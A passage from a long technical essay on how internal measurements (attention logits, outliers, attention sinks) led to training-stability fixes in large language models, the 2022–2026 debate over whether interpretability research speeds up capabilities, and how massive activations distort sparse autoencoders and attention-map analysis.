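Yet one episode shows that a spike can be largely determined before the gradient norm gives useful warning. Near step 199,555, the flagship's loss jumped, and the run restarted from step 199,500. Of the six restarted attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the run passed the same point without a spike. If the attempts used the same data, as the timing suggests, the model or optimizer was already vulnerable at step 199,500, about 40 steps before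 the repeated spikes. Some other internal statistic might have revealed this, but the gradient norm is not reliable that far ahead.

Automatic systems in large runs still react to the loss. The K2 monitor tracks only the training loss, and DeepSeek turns on anticipatory routing after a spike has occurred. *Simulating Training Spikes* comes closer to forecasting, with a simulation that predicted from a saved checkpoint that a run would be spiky. But it covered only instability caused by a β₂ close to 1 and did not predict the step at which a particular spike would occur.

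Internal statistics have been more useful for finding the part of the network that fails. They led the GLM-130B team to the embeddings and DeepSeek to the experts. Both teams found a remedy for that part before they could explain the spikes.

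## 2022–2026: the dispute over interpretability's effect on capabilities, and what counts as interpretability

Since 2022, AI safety researchers have argued over whether interpretability research advances AI capabilities faster than it advances safety. They have argued mostly on web forums, and mostly about detailed explanations of what networks have learned. They rarely mention measurements of attention logits, kurtosis or massive activations, although by early 2023 such measurements had already changed how engineers trained and ran large models. Whether this omission is an oversight depends on how broadly one defines interpretability.

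### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Much of the argument began with Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, a December 2022 architecture for language models that handle longer texts. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text length n. H3 relies on state space models, which carry information forward in a running state, and its computation grows as n log n. For 8,192 tokens, n² is about 630 times n log₂ n, although constant factors change the actual reduction in computation.

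H3's designers named Anthropic's research on induction heads as an inspiration. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came next. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, such a head helps the model follow a later "Ada" with "Lovelace". Knowing that transformers rely on this ability, the designers could require it of a replacement for attention.

Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, thought H3 should change few minds, because other papers had credited interpretability before and, as far as he knew, none of the resulting techniques had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more compute tend to beat hand-designed structure. But he didn't conclude that publishing everything was safe, because so few advances last that each case provides little evidence, and a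 single lasting one could have a very large effect.

A participant in the same discussion was asked which additions to neural networks had survived besides attention, and listed residual connections, better position encodings and layer normalization. Residual connections and normalization are valuable largely because they make deep networks trainable, and QK normalization is a fix of the same kind. Because such fixes help a simple method scale, the bitter lesson is a poor reason to expect little from stability work.

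Chan's point about scaling is also out of date. Most layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next don't use softmax attention, so more efficient alternatives do work in large models, though this doesn't show that the designers of those alternatives needed the research on induction heads.

### Whether to publish

Concern about H3 led Chan and Marius Hobbhahn to ask in 2023 whether researchers should publish work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network. They found no general answer. They recommended first showing work that could greatly advance AI capabilities to a few trusted people, and publishing the rest widely.

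They thought most capability advances had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error, and very few from interpreting particular networks. This didn't reassure them, because they expected better tools to help capabilities and alignment roughly in proportion. The lack of harm so far might only mean that the tools were still poor. They also expected a few publications to have most of the impact, so five harmless minor papers would be little evidence that a major one would be harmless.

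They collected other researchers' opinions, which differed widely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cared more about which research people chose to do than about what they published. He wanted a large, open field and thought beginners worried far too much about accelerating AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have preferred a community that shared its results only internally. Stephen Casper of MIT questioned the focus on interpretability, because basic insights from any part of machine learning carry similar risks. He added that many methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse.

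A contributor who signed as Lucius thought interpretability had not improved capabilities because it was still very bad. He suggested that proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. He expected that much understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability gains.

Recent work supports the view that detailed tools remain weak. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behavior. Agents with tools that read the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

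But training-stability work is an exception to the idea that capability gains require deep understanding. The ViT-22B team found its problem by plotting attention logits, and DeepSeek limited SwiGLU outliers without a full theory of why this helped. Neither needed anything close to what Lucius described. Crude measurements can therefore speed up capabilities research while interpretability is still too weak to do much for alignment.

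The forum writer 1a3orn compared interpretability to software, which improves because thousands of people use it and make small changes. He imagined a standard package for looking inside models, which everyone would use with PyTorch, a common programming library for neural networks. He thought this would probably speed up capabilities, but he preferred a world where capabilities were six months further along and developers routinely looked inside their models.

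James Payor was more pessimistic. He thought that each gain in understanding soon went into building a larger system that nobody understood. His examples were learning a key detail about how gradients flow through a deep network and finding a better way to quantize a network (store its numbers in fewer bits). He apologized for these examples, but the second was a good one, because a year earlier Dettmers and colleagues had used an analysis of outlier dimensions to run 175-billion-parameter models in 8-bit arithmetic.

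### A request for one example

In *Request* (May 2023), Soares asked people to stop deliberately pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He exempted alignment researchers who sometimes did so as a regrettable side effect. One commenter replied that alignment and capabilities work are hard to separate, because a successful interpretability tool is also a debugging tool. The commenter pointed out that graphics programmers have detailed tools for inspecting their systems, while people often build complex neural networks without such tools.

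Another commenter said transparency research had so far had "pretty much zero" effect on capabilities, and asked for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced. The only specific answer was Hyena, a successor to H3 that also drew on research into induction heads. That answer depended on Hyena working as well as its paper promised.

The challenger may have been Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Comments from his account, Dan H, make the same case in similar words. He wants researchers to settle such questions by measuring whether a method improves a safety score, such as the detection of hidden malicious behavior, and whether it also improves general capabilities. If it improves only the safety score, that is reasonable evidence that the work favors safety.

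This is a sensible test for a method applied directly to a model, but it misses capability gains that come from using what researchers learn. The test would show no effect from discovering induction heads or recording a model's largest attention logit, because neither makes an existing model more accurate. Capabilities improve only when somebody uses the finding to change the architecture or the training recipe, possibly years later and at another company.

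The ViT-22B team's use of QK normalization, published earlier in 2023, was one better answer than Hyena. It was a substantial advance, and it came from looking at values inside a failing model. Nobody in the thread mentioned it, and the challenger might have replied that plotting logits is ordinary engineering rather than transparency research.

### Rockets and textbooks

The dispute returned when *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (plex, 2024) compared interpretability to the American space program. That program consumed 4.4% of the federal budget at its peak, and landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires much the same technology as hitting a chosen city. Similarly, plex suggested that partly opening the black box could help companies notice where their models' internals are inefficient.

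This fairly describes much of the research on outliers and attention sinks. But *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* again uses Hyena as its technical example, and Hyena's developers credited evaluation on "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks" as well as a few simple design principles.

One commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities, and that the paper introducing a technique is weak evidence that the technique is any good. Someone else offered to bet against this. Chris Olah, a founder of the field who now works at Anthropic, had shaped how many people think about neural networks. His influence might resemble that of a good linear algebra textbook, which improves research in ways that are hard to see in any one result.

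The first commenter accepted that such influence is hard to trace but thought the most important intuitions came from elsewhere. Neither could prove the other wrong without a way to measure diffuse influence. Stability fixes are easier to judge because the papers often report both the measurement that revealed a problem and the change that followed.

Other criticism concerns interpretability's future effects. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* warns that successfully using interpretability for safety could also help with capabilities. Even the commenter who saw no major contribution so far expected interpretability to start helping with capabilities as it improved, though perhaps no more than direct work would.

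### Outliers and sinks enter the argument

Activation statistics clearly became part of the dispute in August 2025, when Stanford researcher Christopher Potts listed cases in which he thought interpretability had improved models. He wrote the essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), for a meeting organized by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. His list includes H3 and the registers that improved vision transformers. He also credits the study of outlier values and attention sinks with "numerous fundamental improvements".

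Potts's earliest example is a more direct counterexample to the 2023 challenge than Hyena was. He writes that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a new way to trace a network's outputs to its inputs and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. If he is right, the challenger's sweeping claim about the track record was wrong, although a ten-year-old case involving image models is limited evidence about modern language models.

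Potts's claim about outliers and sinks is harder to assess because he doesn't list the improvements or ask whether engineers would have made them anyway. He concedes that much of this analysis was informal and mixed with intuition and trial and error, but he still counts it as interpretability. Hendrycks treated transparency as a safety field with almost no effect on capabilities. Potts takes nearly the opposite view, since he sees many improvements to models and no clear success story for safety.

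AI companies also describe different purposes for interpretability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for it on safety grounds, saying that many of the risks of generative AI arise from not understanding what happens inside the models. Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools during training to control what a model learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design. It compares current training to driving with a badly connected steering wheel and correcting course only every few hours. Since Goodfire aims to shape training, any efficiency gain from its approach would hardly be accidental.

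The safety debate probably underrated activation statistics, since they were nearly absent from the earlier exchanges. Payor remarked briefly on gradients and quantization, and almost everyone else discussed H3 or Hyena. Training teams, meanwhile, were logging activation statistics, publishing what they found and changing their models accordingly, though they rarely called this interpretability.

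### Three definitions

In the narrow sense, interpretability means explaining a computation that a network has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which has many authors from companies, universities and nonprofit groups, states a similar aim of understanding the mechanisms underlying a network's capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. This aim is compatible with improving training, but a measurement counts as interpretability only if it helps explain how the network does something.

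The middle definition of interpretability includes any study that explains internal representations. This adds research on why activations have the structure they do, even if that structure performs no useful computation.

*Broad: any use of internal values.* This adds logging, alarms and automatic corrections, whether or not anybody learns anything about the network from them.

Four examples show where the definitions differ:

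| Example | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotting the largest attention logit on a dashboard | No | No | Yes |
| Measuring kurtosis in models with rotated coordinates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing how the first token becomes an attention sink | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A plot of the largest logit shows that some head has very large scores, but not which tokens it attends to, what it contributes or why its scores grew.

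The kurtosis experiments at Anthropic explained something about representations, but they do not meet the narrow definition of interpretability, because the model did not need its outliers and there was no useful computation to explain.

The massive-activation experiments come closer to explaining a learned mechanism in the ordinary sense. They showed that the model uses these values as constants, but not the steps by which later layers depend on them. Later research on attention sinks supplied many of those steps, so it does explain such a mechanism.

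### Should a dashboard count?

Potts gives one reason to count such analysis as interpretability. If skeptics exclude every analysis that improves a model, their claim that interpretability never improves models becomes true by definition. Some interpretability researchers are also broadening their scope. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes working on any important problem where the team's skills help, with much of the work not mechanistic, and judging progress by results on test tasks.

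The history of attention entropy is a better argument for counting training diagnostics as interpretability. Clark and colleagues computed it for a fully trained BERT model, which almost everyone would call interpretability, and Zhai and colleagues later logged it in failing training runs. It would be odd not to count the same calculation just because the network was still training.

Monitoring can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in the loss. For example, Moonshot's engineers found by logging each head separately that only a few heads had growing logits.

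The argument against counting these diagnostics as interpretability is that a reading can be useful without any understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes this objection to activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They may be useful, but the essay treats them as a learned interface rather than an explanation of the mechanism. The objection applies even more strongly to the maximum attention logit that QK-Clip monitors, because QK-Clip treats a head the same way whether the head is copying names or attending to punctuation.

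The broad definition also includes far too much. Gradient clipping and Adam use values from inside the training process, so nearly every large training run of the past decade would count as interpretability. It would then be true that interpretability speeds up capabilities, but no more informative than saying that optimizers do.

A better test of whether a diagnostic counts as interpretability is how it is used. Engineers are doing a modest form of interpretability when they use a plot to work out which part of a network is failing and why, then check their explanation by changing that part. Software that compares a measurement with a threshold and adjusts the weights is a control system. By this test, Moonshot's per-head logging counts as interpretability, at least in part, but the finished QK-Clip rule does not. The ViT-22B plot also counts, because it helped the team connect divergence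 to saturated attention and test a remedy.

### How the verdict on spillover changes

Under the narrow definition of interpretability, this line of work has had little effect on capabilities. The most complete explanations of attention sinks date from 2026, after teams had already adopted QK normalization, learned sinks and gates. Those explanations can't have produced these fixes, though they could still improve later designs.

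The case for spillover is much stronger under the middle definition, which covers the outlier analysis behind 8-bit inference, the research on attention sinks that DeepSeek credits for part of its V4 design, and the Anthropic note that influenced outlier-safe pre-training. But some of these researchers had practical aims from the start, so even under this definition, only part of the benefit came from work done for understanding or safety.

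The broad definition adds the largest practical successes, including QK-Clip and the routine monitoring of very large training runs. Under it, interpretability can be credited with much more capability progress, but spillover barely increases, because the engineers who did this additional work were trying to train better models.

Hendrycks and Potts can therefore both be largely right about recent language models. Explaining learned computations has had little visible effect on how companies train these models, but looking at internal values has had a large one. The distinction also matters for the publication debate. If interpretability researchers had agreed in 2023 to keep sensitive results private, the agreement might have covered Anthropic's note on privileged bases, but it would not have stopped Google's engineers from plotting their attention logits or publishing the remedy.

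## Who made each discovery, and whether the fix needed it

Most of these fixes came from people trying to train a model or run one efficiently. Only one of the nine cases below began with interpretability researchers at a company that gives safety as a reason for such work. The third column describes what each group was working on, since one company can have several kinds of team.

| Case | First finder | Kind of team | Stated aim | Diagnosis before fix? | What the adopting paper cites |
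|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | Henry and colleagues (2020); for stability, Gilmer and colleagues at Google (2023) | Applied translation research; training | Better translation with little data; stable large models | No in 2020, yes in 2023 | Dehghani and colleagues cite Gilmer's unpublished work but not Henry and colleagues |
| Small-scale proxies | Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) | Training | Study instability without large amounts of compute | The method is itself a way to diagnose | The Qwen Team cites Wortsman and colleagues |
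| Optimizer-made outliers | Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) | Safety-motivated interpretability | Explain why outliers sit at single coordinates | Yes | Park and colleagues cite the note on the cause; Kaul and colleagues cite it only for ruling out numerical precision |
| Sinks and massive activations | Clark and colleagues (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2023), Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) | Academic analysis; efficiency | Learn what heads do; process long texts; explain extreme values | Yes | Qiu and colleagues credit Xiao and colleagues with identifying sinks |
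| Gated attention | Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm (2023); again, Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba and four universities (2025) | Efficiency; training | Convert models to 8 bits; isolate what gates contribute | Yes in 2023, no in 2025 | Qiu and colleagues name the Qualcomm paper as the closest earlier work |
| Learned sinks | Miller (2023) with a fixed 1; OpenAI (2025) with a learned number | Independent programmer; training | Let a head contribute nothing (Miller) | Partly: Miller argued from the softmax formula | DeepSeek cites OpenAI and Xiao and colleagues |
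| FP8 outlier fixes | Fishman and colleagues (2025) | Efficiency | Train on trillions of tokens in 8 bits | Yes | Hernández-Cano and colleagues compare their design with Smooth-SwiGLU |
| QK-Clip | Moonshot's Kimi Team (2025) | Training | Learn more from each token by using Muon | Yes | *Motif 3* starts from Moonshot's rule |
| SwiGLU clamping | OpenAI (2025), then DeepSeek (2026) | Training | Stop loss spikes from recurring (DeepSeek) | Yes at DeepSeek | DeepSeek cites OpenAI and two earlier uses of clamping |

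Citations are an imperfect record of how QK normalization spread. The ViT-22B paper by Dehghani and colleagues attributes the method to a manuscript by Justin Gilmer, Andrea Schioppa and Jeremy Cohen, listed as forthcoming. Gilmer is also an author of both the ViT-22B paper and the small-scale proxies paper, so the idea spread through him before there was anything to cite. Cohen had led the research on Adam's curvature limit, so the people behind this diagnosis were specialists in optimization, not interpretability.

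Kaul and colleagues may have drawn more on earlier work than their citations show. They knew of the Anthropic note but do not credit it for the idea that Adam might be responsible. They also present the softmax with an added 1 as their own solution, and cite Miller's blog post only for a claim about outliers that they dispute. They may have reached both ideas independently, and the citations don't show whether they did.

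### Four tests

A fix needed a diagnosis if it would have come much later, or not at all, without one. Nobody can rerun the history, but four questions help:

1. Did the diagnosis come first?
2. Did it pick the place to intervene?
3. How many variants would a blind search have needed?
4. Did another route reach the same fix, or the same benefit?

The table above answers the first question, and the table below gives rough answers to the others. The second table leaves out small-scale proxies because they are a way of testing fixes, and it lists DeepSeek-V4's two remedies separately because their answers differ.

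| Fix | Did diagnosis pick the place? | Blind search | Another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | Yes, for stability | Short: a layer has few places for another normalization | Translation research |
| Optimizers that avoid outliers | Yes, for OrthoAdam | Long: few people would suspect the optimizer | Teams adopted Muon because it learns faster |
| Gated attention | Yes in 2023, no in 2025 | Short: five positions | The 2025 sweep |
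| Learned sinks | Yes | Short: one extra number per head | Gates |
| Smooth-SwiGLU | Yes | Short: a handful of tensors to test | Finer scales, as in DeepSeek-V3 |
| QK-Clip | Yes, down to single heads | Long: several untargeted changes failed | QuacK, or attention that allows QK normalization |
| SwiGLU clamping | Yes at DeepSeek | Short | Copying OpenAI's design |
| Anticipatory routing | Yes | Long | Other designs that avoid spikes |

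The length of a blind search can be made more precise. If a team has N equally plausible options, k of them work, and it never repeats one, the average number of trials until the first success is

(N + 1) / (k + 1)

Suppose engineers have four possible fixes for each of six parts of a network, and only one of the 24 works. Trying them in random order takes 12.5 trials on average. If a measurement shows which part is failing, only four fixes remain and the average falls to 2.5, so the diagnosis saves ten trials.

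The compute needed for ten trials depends on their size. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. In the main gate comparison by Qiu and colleagues, each model had 2.54 billion active parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²¹ operations. DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million. If we assume that testing a remedy on that model takes 5,000 steps, about the length of the deepest rollback in the K2 flagship's run, one trial takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or 23 times as many as training a gate variant.

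Ten full-size trials would therefore use about 14% of the compute for DeepSeek's run, while ten gate variants would use about 0.6%. Diagnosis is much more valuable for failures that appear only in the full-size model than for problems a team can test on a small one.

Small-scale proxies let researchers test fixes with little compute, which reduces the need to understand a failure before trying to fix it. But Wortsman and colleagues could trust their proxies partly because the attention logits in small models grew as they had in large ones. Without that measurement, it would have been less clear whether small models that diverged at high learning rates were failing for the same reason as large ones.

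### QK normalization

Henry and colleagues published query-key normalization in 2020, but teams began using it for stability only in 2023. This is good evidence for the value of diagnosis, because the fix was already public and easy to add, but teams didn't know that large queries and keys were ruining training runs.

The GLM-130B team saw attention logits overflow in 2022 but still missed the fix, so measuring the right quantity was not enough to find it.

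Engineers would arguably have found the fix anyway. Normalization was already the standard tool for controlling the size of vectors. A team could try normalizing five things besides the input to each block: the queries and keys, the values, the attention output, the feed-forward output or the embeddings. Only one of these options works, and trying them in random order would take three attempts on average to find it. Google's researchers did not cite Henry and colleagues. If that means they reached the method independently, two groups arrived at it from unrelated problems within three years, which makes a third discovery likely.

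But engineers search only when they think there is something to find. Before ViT-22B, researchers had dealt with unstable vision transformers by lowering the learning rate as models grew. That worked, with some loss of quality, so they had little reason to look further. The plot of the attention logits showed a specific cause of the instability that they could remove. Without the plot, the fix would probably have come a year or two later, though this is a guess.

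### Gated attention

The Qualcomm team's fix for compressing models came from its diagnosis. In 2023, the team inferred from idle attention heads that a gate would help, and the gate shrank outliers as the team's explanation implied.

The 2025 version of gating, which Alibaba and Arcee put into large models, came from a sweep. Nobody needed to measure attention to think of trying gates. Qiu and colleagues trace gating back to recurrent networks of the 1990s and list many later architectures that use it. One of them, the Forgetting Transformer, had already applied a gate to the output of softmax attention and improved performance.

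Once the team had decided to try gates, a useful one was easy to find. The main comparison included 11 gate variants, and eight lowered perplexity by at least 0.15. Gates worked at two of the five positions, so someone trying positions at random would find a useful one in two trials on average. The whole sweep also took relatively little compute, since thirty runs of the size used in the main comparison would take about 2% as much as training DeepSeek's largest V4 model.

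The team discovered the stability benefit when it noticed fewer loss spikes in its ordinary training curves, so this discovery did not need internal measurements either. It then designed harder tests with more layers and higher learning rates.

Diagnosis did help after the fix existed. The team found that the gate had removed the attention sink, and gives this as its reason for testing the model on long texts, where the gate's advantage was largest. A team that had measured only perplexity might have adopted the gate for a modest gain and discovered its advantage on long texts much later.

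The gate is the clearest case of a fix that did not need a diagnosis. It is weaker evidence that the earlier diagnosis was useless, because Qiu and colleagues knew the Qualcomm paper. They could have got the idea from it that gating attention was worth a large sweep, even if they did not build directly on its design.

### DeepSeek-V4's two remedies

DeepSeek linked its loss spikes to outliers in the expert layers, then found two remedies it could not fully explain. These remedies depended on the outlier measurement to different degrees.

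Clamping the SwiGLU values depended least on the diagnosis. OpenAI had already done it, and DeepSeek also cites two older papers that limit numerical ranges to stabilize training, one of them the Gemma 2 report. A team that copied OpenAI's design would have had the same protection without measuring anything. The diagnosis gave DeepSeek a reason to choose this technique from the many published ones.

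Anticipatory routing is different because it chooses experts with out-of-date parameters and slows training, which hardly anyone would accept without already suspecting that routing and outliers were making each other worse. The engineers still had to find a version that worked, and their suspicion could have been right even though they couldn't fully explain why the fix worked.

The main objection is that DeepSeek does not say how many remedies failed. The diagnosis was very informative if DeepSeek tried two remedies and both worked, but if it tried 50, the measurement may have done little more than suggest where to begin.

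### QK-Clip and the result it protected

QK-Clip cannot run without the measurement that triggers it. The Kimi Team learned which heads to clip by logging each head separately. Less targeted changes to the training of the query and key weights had already failed.

Moonshot used QK-Clip to control exploding logits, a side effect of training with Muon. Without a remedy, the engineers could have gone back to AdamW, where they saw the problem less often. But *Kimi K2* describes the team's aim as token efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each token, because high-quality human text is scarce. Their own experiments had shown that Muon performs substantially better than AdamW with the same compute and data, and measuring the logits helped them keep that advantage.

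Moonshot could also have kept Muon and changed the attention design, as DeepSeek later did, or slowed the growth of the logits, as Anson and Aitchison did with QuacK. QuacK does not use the largest logit, so it is good evidence that a fix without it was possible. However, its tests were short, and nobody had published it when Moonshot needed a fix.

Once QK-Clip is part of the training software, a team also no longer needs to understand each occurrence of the instability. The diagnosis was necessary once, but later users such as Motif can mostly use the fix without repeating it.

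### Measuring at all, and who does it

These cases are fairly strong evidence that it is worth measuring what happens inside a model during training, but much weaker evidence that safety-motivated researchers had to be the ones to do it.

If training teams had logged only the loss, Google's engineers would have seen ViT-22B diverge without knowing that attention was responsible, Moonshot would have had no measurement to trigger a clip, and DeepSeek would have had little reason to look at routing. Teams would still have found some of the fixes through copying and sweeps, but several large runs would probably have cost more or used more cautious settings.

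If training teams had instead logged everything they did, and only the Anthropic note were missing, QK normalization, QK-Clip, SwiGLU clamping and the FP8 fixes would look much the same. Research on how optimizers create outliers would be different.

Even there, the note had only a limited head start. Elhage and colleagues published it in March 2023, starting from Dettmers's work on compression. They listed several follow-up experiments but decided not to pursue them. By the end of 2024, other groups had trained models with SGD and with rotated versions of Adam, and had reached a firmer conclusion about the optimizer. Kaul and colleagues say they began their own investigation because they wanted to understand transformers better, so safety-minded teams were not the only ones curious about these outliers.

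The later groups knew about the note, so their work cannot show how long the discovery would have taken without it. A delay of one or two years seems most likely, though it might have been several, because compression researchers had a strong practical reason to ask what caused outliers and comparing optimizers is a standard experiment. The delay would have mattered even less in practice, since the largest low-precision runs limit the effects of outliers instead of preventing them, and teams were adopting Muon for other reasons.

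Sun, Canziani and colleagues at New York University separated attention sinks from massive activations, which helps a designer who wants to remove only one of them. But their paper appeared in March 2026, too late to influence the gates and learned sinks already in large models.

### If experiments become cheap

If trials take little enough compute, a team may prefer to run a hundred of them instead of working out what is wrong. Recent results on automated research are relevant here, although applying them to training stability is an inference.

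*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. The model under test plans the experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on an H100 GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time. A researcher that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as twice as good.

Across eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best human expert (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost per run. If the same advantage applied to a search in which experts need 30 trials, the model would need about 13 (range: 7 to 26). Jaffe and Sherburn also estimate that this advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

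The case for diagnosis is weaker when small models reproduce the problem, because an automated researcher could test every possible position for a gate or a normalization in a few days without first explaining attention sinks. The gate sweep suggests that such a search can succeed.

*TasteVal* rewards getting more from each experiment, and looking inside a failing model before choosing the next test is one way to do that. The models may therefore score well because they diagnose well, so their scores do not show that blind search is replacing diagnosis. The final quality of their results has also improved more slowly than their efficiency. It has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

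The scale is also very different. Forty hours of training on an H100, at 40% of its peak BF16 speed, is about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a hundredth of one run in the gate sweep. *TasteVal* is therefore weak evidence about failures that appear only after trillions of tokens, where each trial still takes a lot of compute however well a model chooses which ones to run.

*IdeaTaste (2026)* points to another limit by comparing more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with what people in the same four fields later published. The agents were better at finding general directions than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. For example, shrinking the weights of one head by the square root of a measured ratio is a concrete approach to the general direction of controlling the attention logits. However, the benchmark measures agreement with published work,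 so it gives no credit for a good idea that nobody else had.

Automation may reduce the value of particular researchers more than it reduces the value of measurement. An agent that can run a hundred training experiments can also log the largest logit in each, compare the failed runs with the others, and test a suspected cause by changing one part. If agents do this routinely, training teams will have more diagnoses, and a diagnosis published by a safety-motivated group will matter less to capabilities.

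## What safety research gains from the same measurements

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning as one of the field's goals. The monitoring tools use the same activations that training teams log, and massive activations and attention sinks distort their results. Work on these outliers has therefore also helped safety research, mostly by showing where its tools give wrong results.

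### Misleading similarities and attention maps

Timkey and van Schijndel warned in 2021 that outlier coordinates distort cosine similarity, and largely fixed this by standardizing each coordinate. But standardizing cannot recover information that a vector barely contains. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, once the first token's massive activation had formed, the token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction regardless of the text. A tool that reads this token in a middle layer will probably find little information about the text.

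Attention maps are hard to read when the first token takes most of the attention. Dropping that token and rescaling the rest can make a head look active when it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. For example, if a head gives 96% of its attention to the first token and 3% and 1% to two others, rescaling turns the 3% and 1% into 75% and 25%, and the head seems to focus on one token. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's value vector, without rescaling, shows how little the head contributes.

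### A good score that hides a third of the error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept, which would let them read a model's activations as a list of concepts. They often judge an SAE by how much of the variance in the activations it explains.

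Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten language models. In the middle layers, massive activations put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If w is that direction's share, then

unexplained variance = w · (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) · (unexplained share of the rest)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction held about 99.89% of the variance (w ≈ 0.9989), and the SAE reproduced it almost perfectly. The SAE missed 33% of the remaining variance, but that was only 0.04% of the total, so it seemed to explain 99.96% of the variance.

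The second common measure is a feature's importance, meaning how much the model's loss rises when researchers set that feature to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

This happens because an SAE can build the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose it has to produce the vector (100, 0). It can use a single feature pointing along (1, 0) with an activation of 100. It can also use two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with activations of 83.3 each, because their second coordinates cancel. The usual training objective limits only the number of active features, so different seeds learn different combinations. Setting one of the two features to zero leaves (50, 66.7) or (50, −66.7), which has a large second coordinate. Such a feature looks important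 mainly because removing it breaks the cancellation.

Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by penalizing the sum of the activations, which is 100 for the first solution and about 167 for the second. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of top-50 features that recurred across seeds from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed reconstruction error. Their main remedy removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding features that partly align with the dominant direction from the ranking works about as well.

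The corrected rankings were more useful, though sometimes only slightly. In one test, the researchers used five top-ranked features to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". Leaving out the aligned features raised the success rate from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, the rate was 64–65% with or without a correction.

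Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect something in a model's activations, may be less affected by the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan trained probes on SAE features, removing that direction changed average accuracy on four text-classification tasks by less than one percentage point in every model. A probe learns its own weights, so it can ignore unhelpful features.

### When dropping the first token works

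*Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, leaves out start, end and padding tokens during training. Whether this removes the distortion depends on the model, as measurements by Delisle and Tan show:

| Model | Dominant direction's share of variance, all tokens | Without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
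| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping these tokens fails in Pythia and Qwen because other tokens have large values too. It also fails in Llama if the text has no start marker, in which case the share stays at 91%.

Normalization also has mixed results. *Gemma Scope* divides all vectors from a layer by the same number, which makes layers comparable but leaves outliers as large relative to everything else. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalize each token's vector separately, which does reduce outliers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, per-token normalization increased the unexplained share outside the dominant direction from 32% to 47%.

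A third option is to discard unusually long vectors, which make up only about 0.8% of tokens in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B. But the model depends on those tokens. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without the long vectors and then used it to reconstruct every token, the model's loss rose to 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for an ordinary SAE.

### Features that never activate

Coordinates with nearly the same large value on every token cause a different problem. A feature with weights w responds to w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ), where x is the activation vector and μ is its average over tokens. If μ is very long, the first term determines the result, and features pointing away from μ never activate.

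Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, derived how many features this affects at the start of training. With γ as the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, the share in a sample of 100,000 tokens is

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.001% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15. Competition for the limited number of active features eliminates many more. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, 98% of features were dead at the start, and subtracting μ reduced this to under 5%.

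The problem is much less serious for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every one they tried. Subtracting the average does not solve the problem of the dominant direction, which persisted even though Delisle and Tan had already subtracted it.

### Massive activations and adversarial robustness

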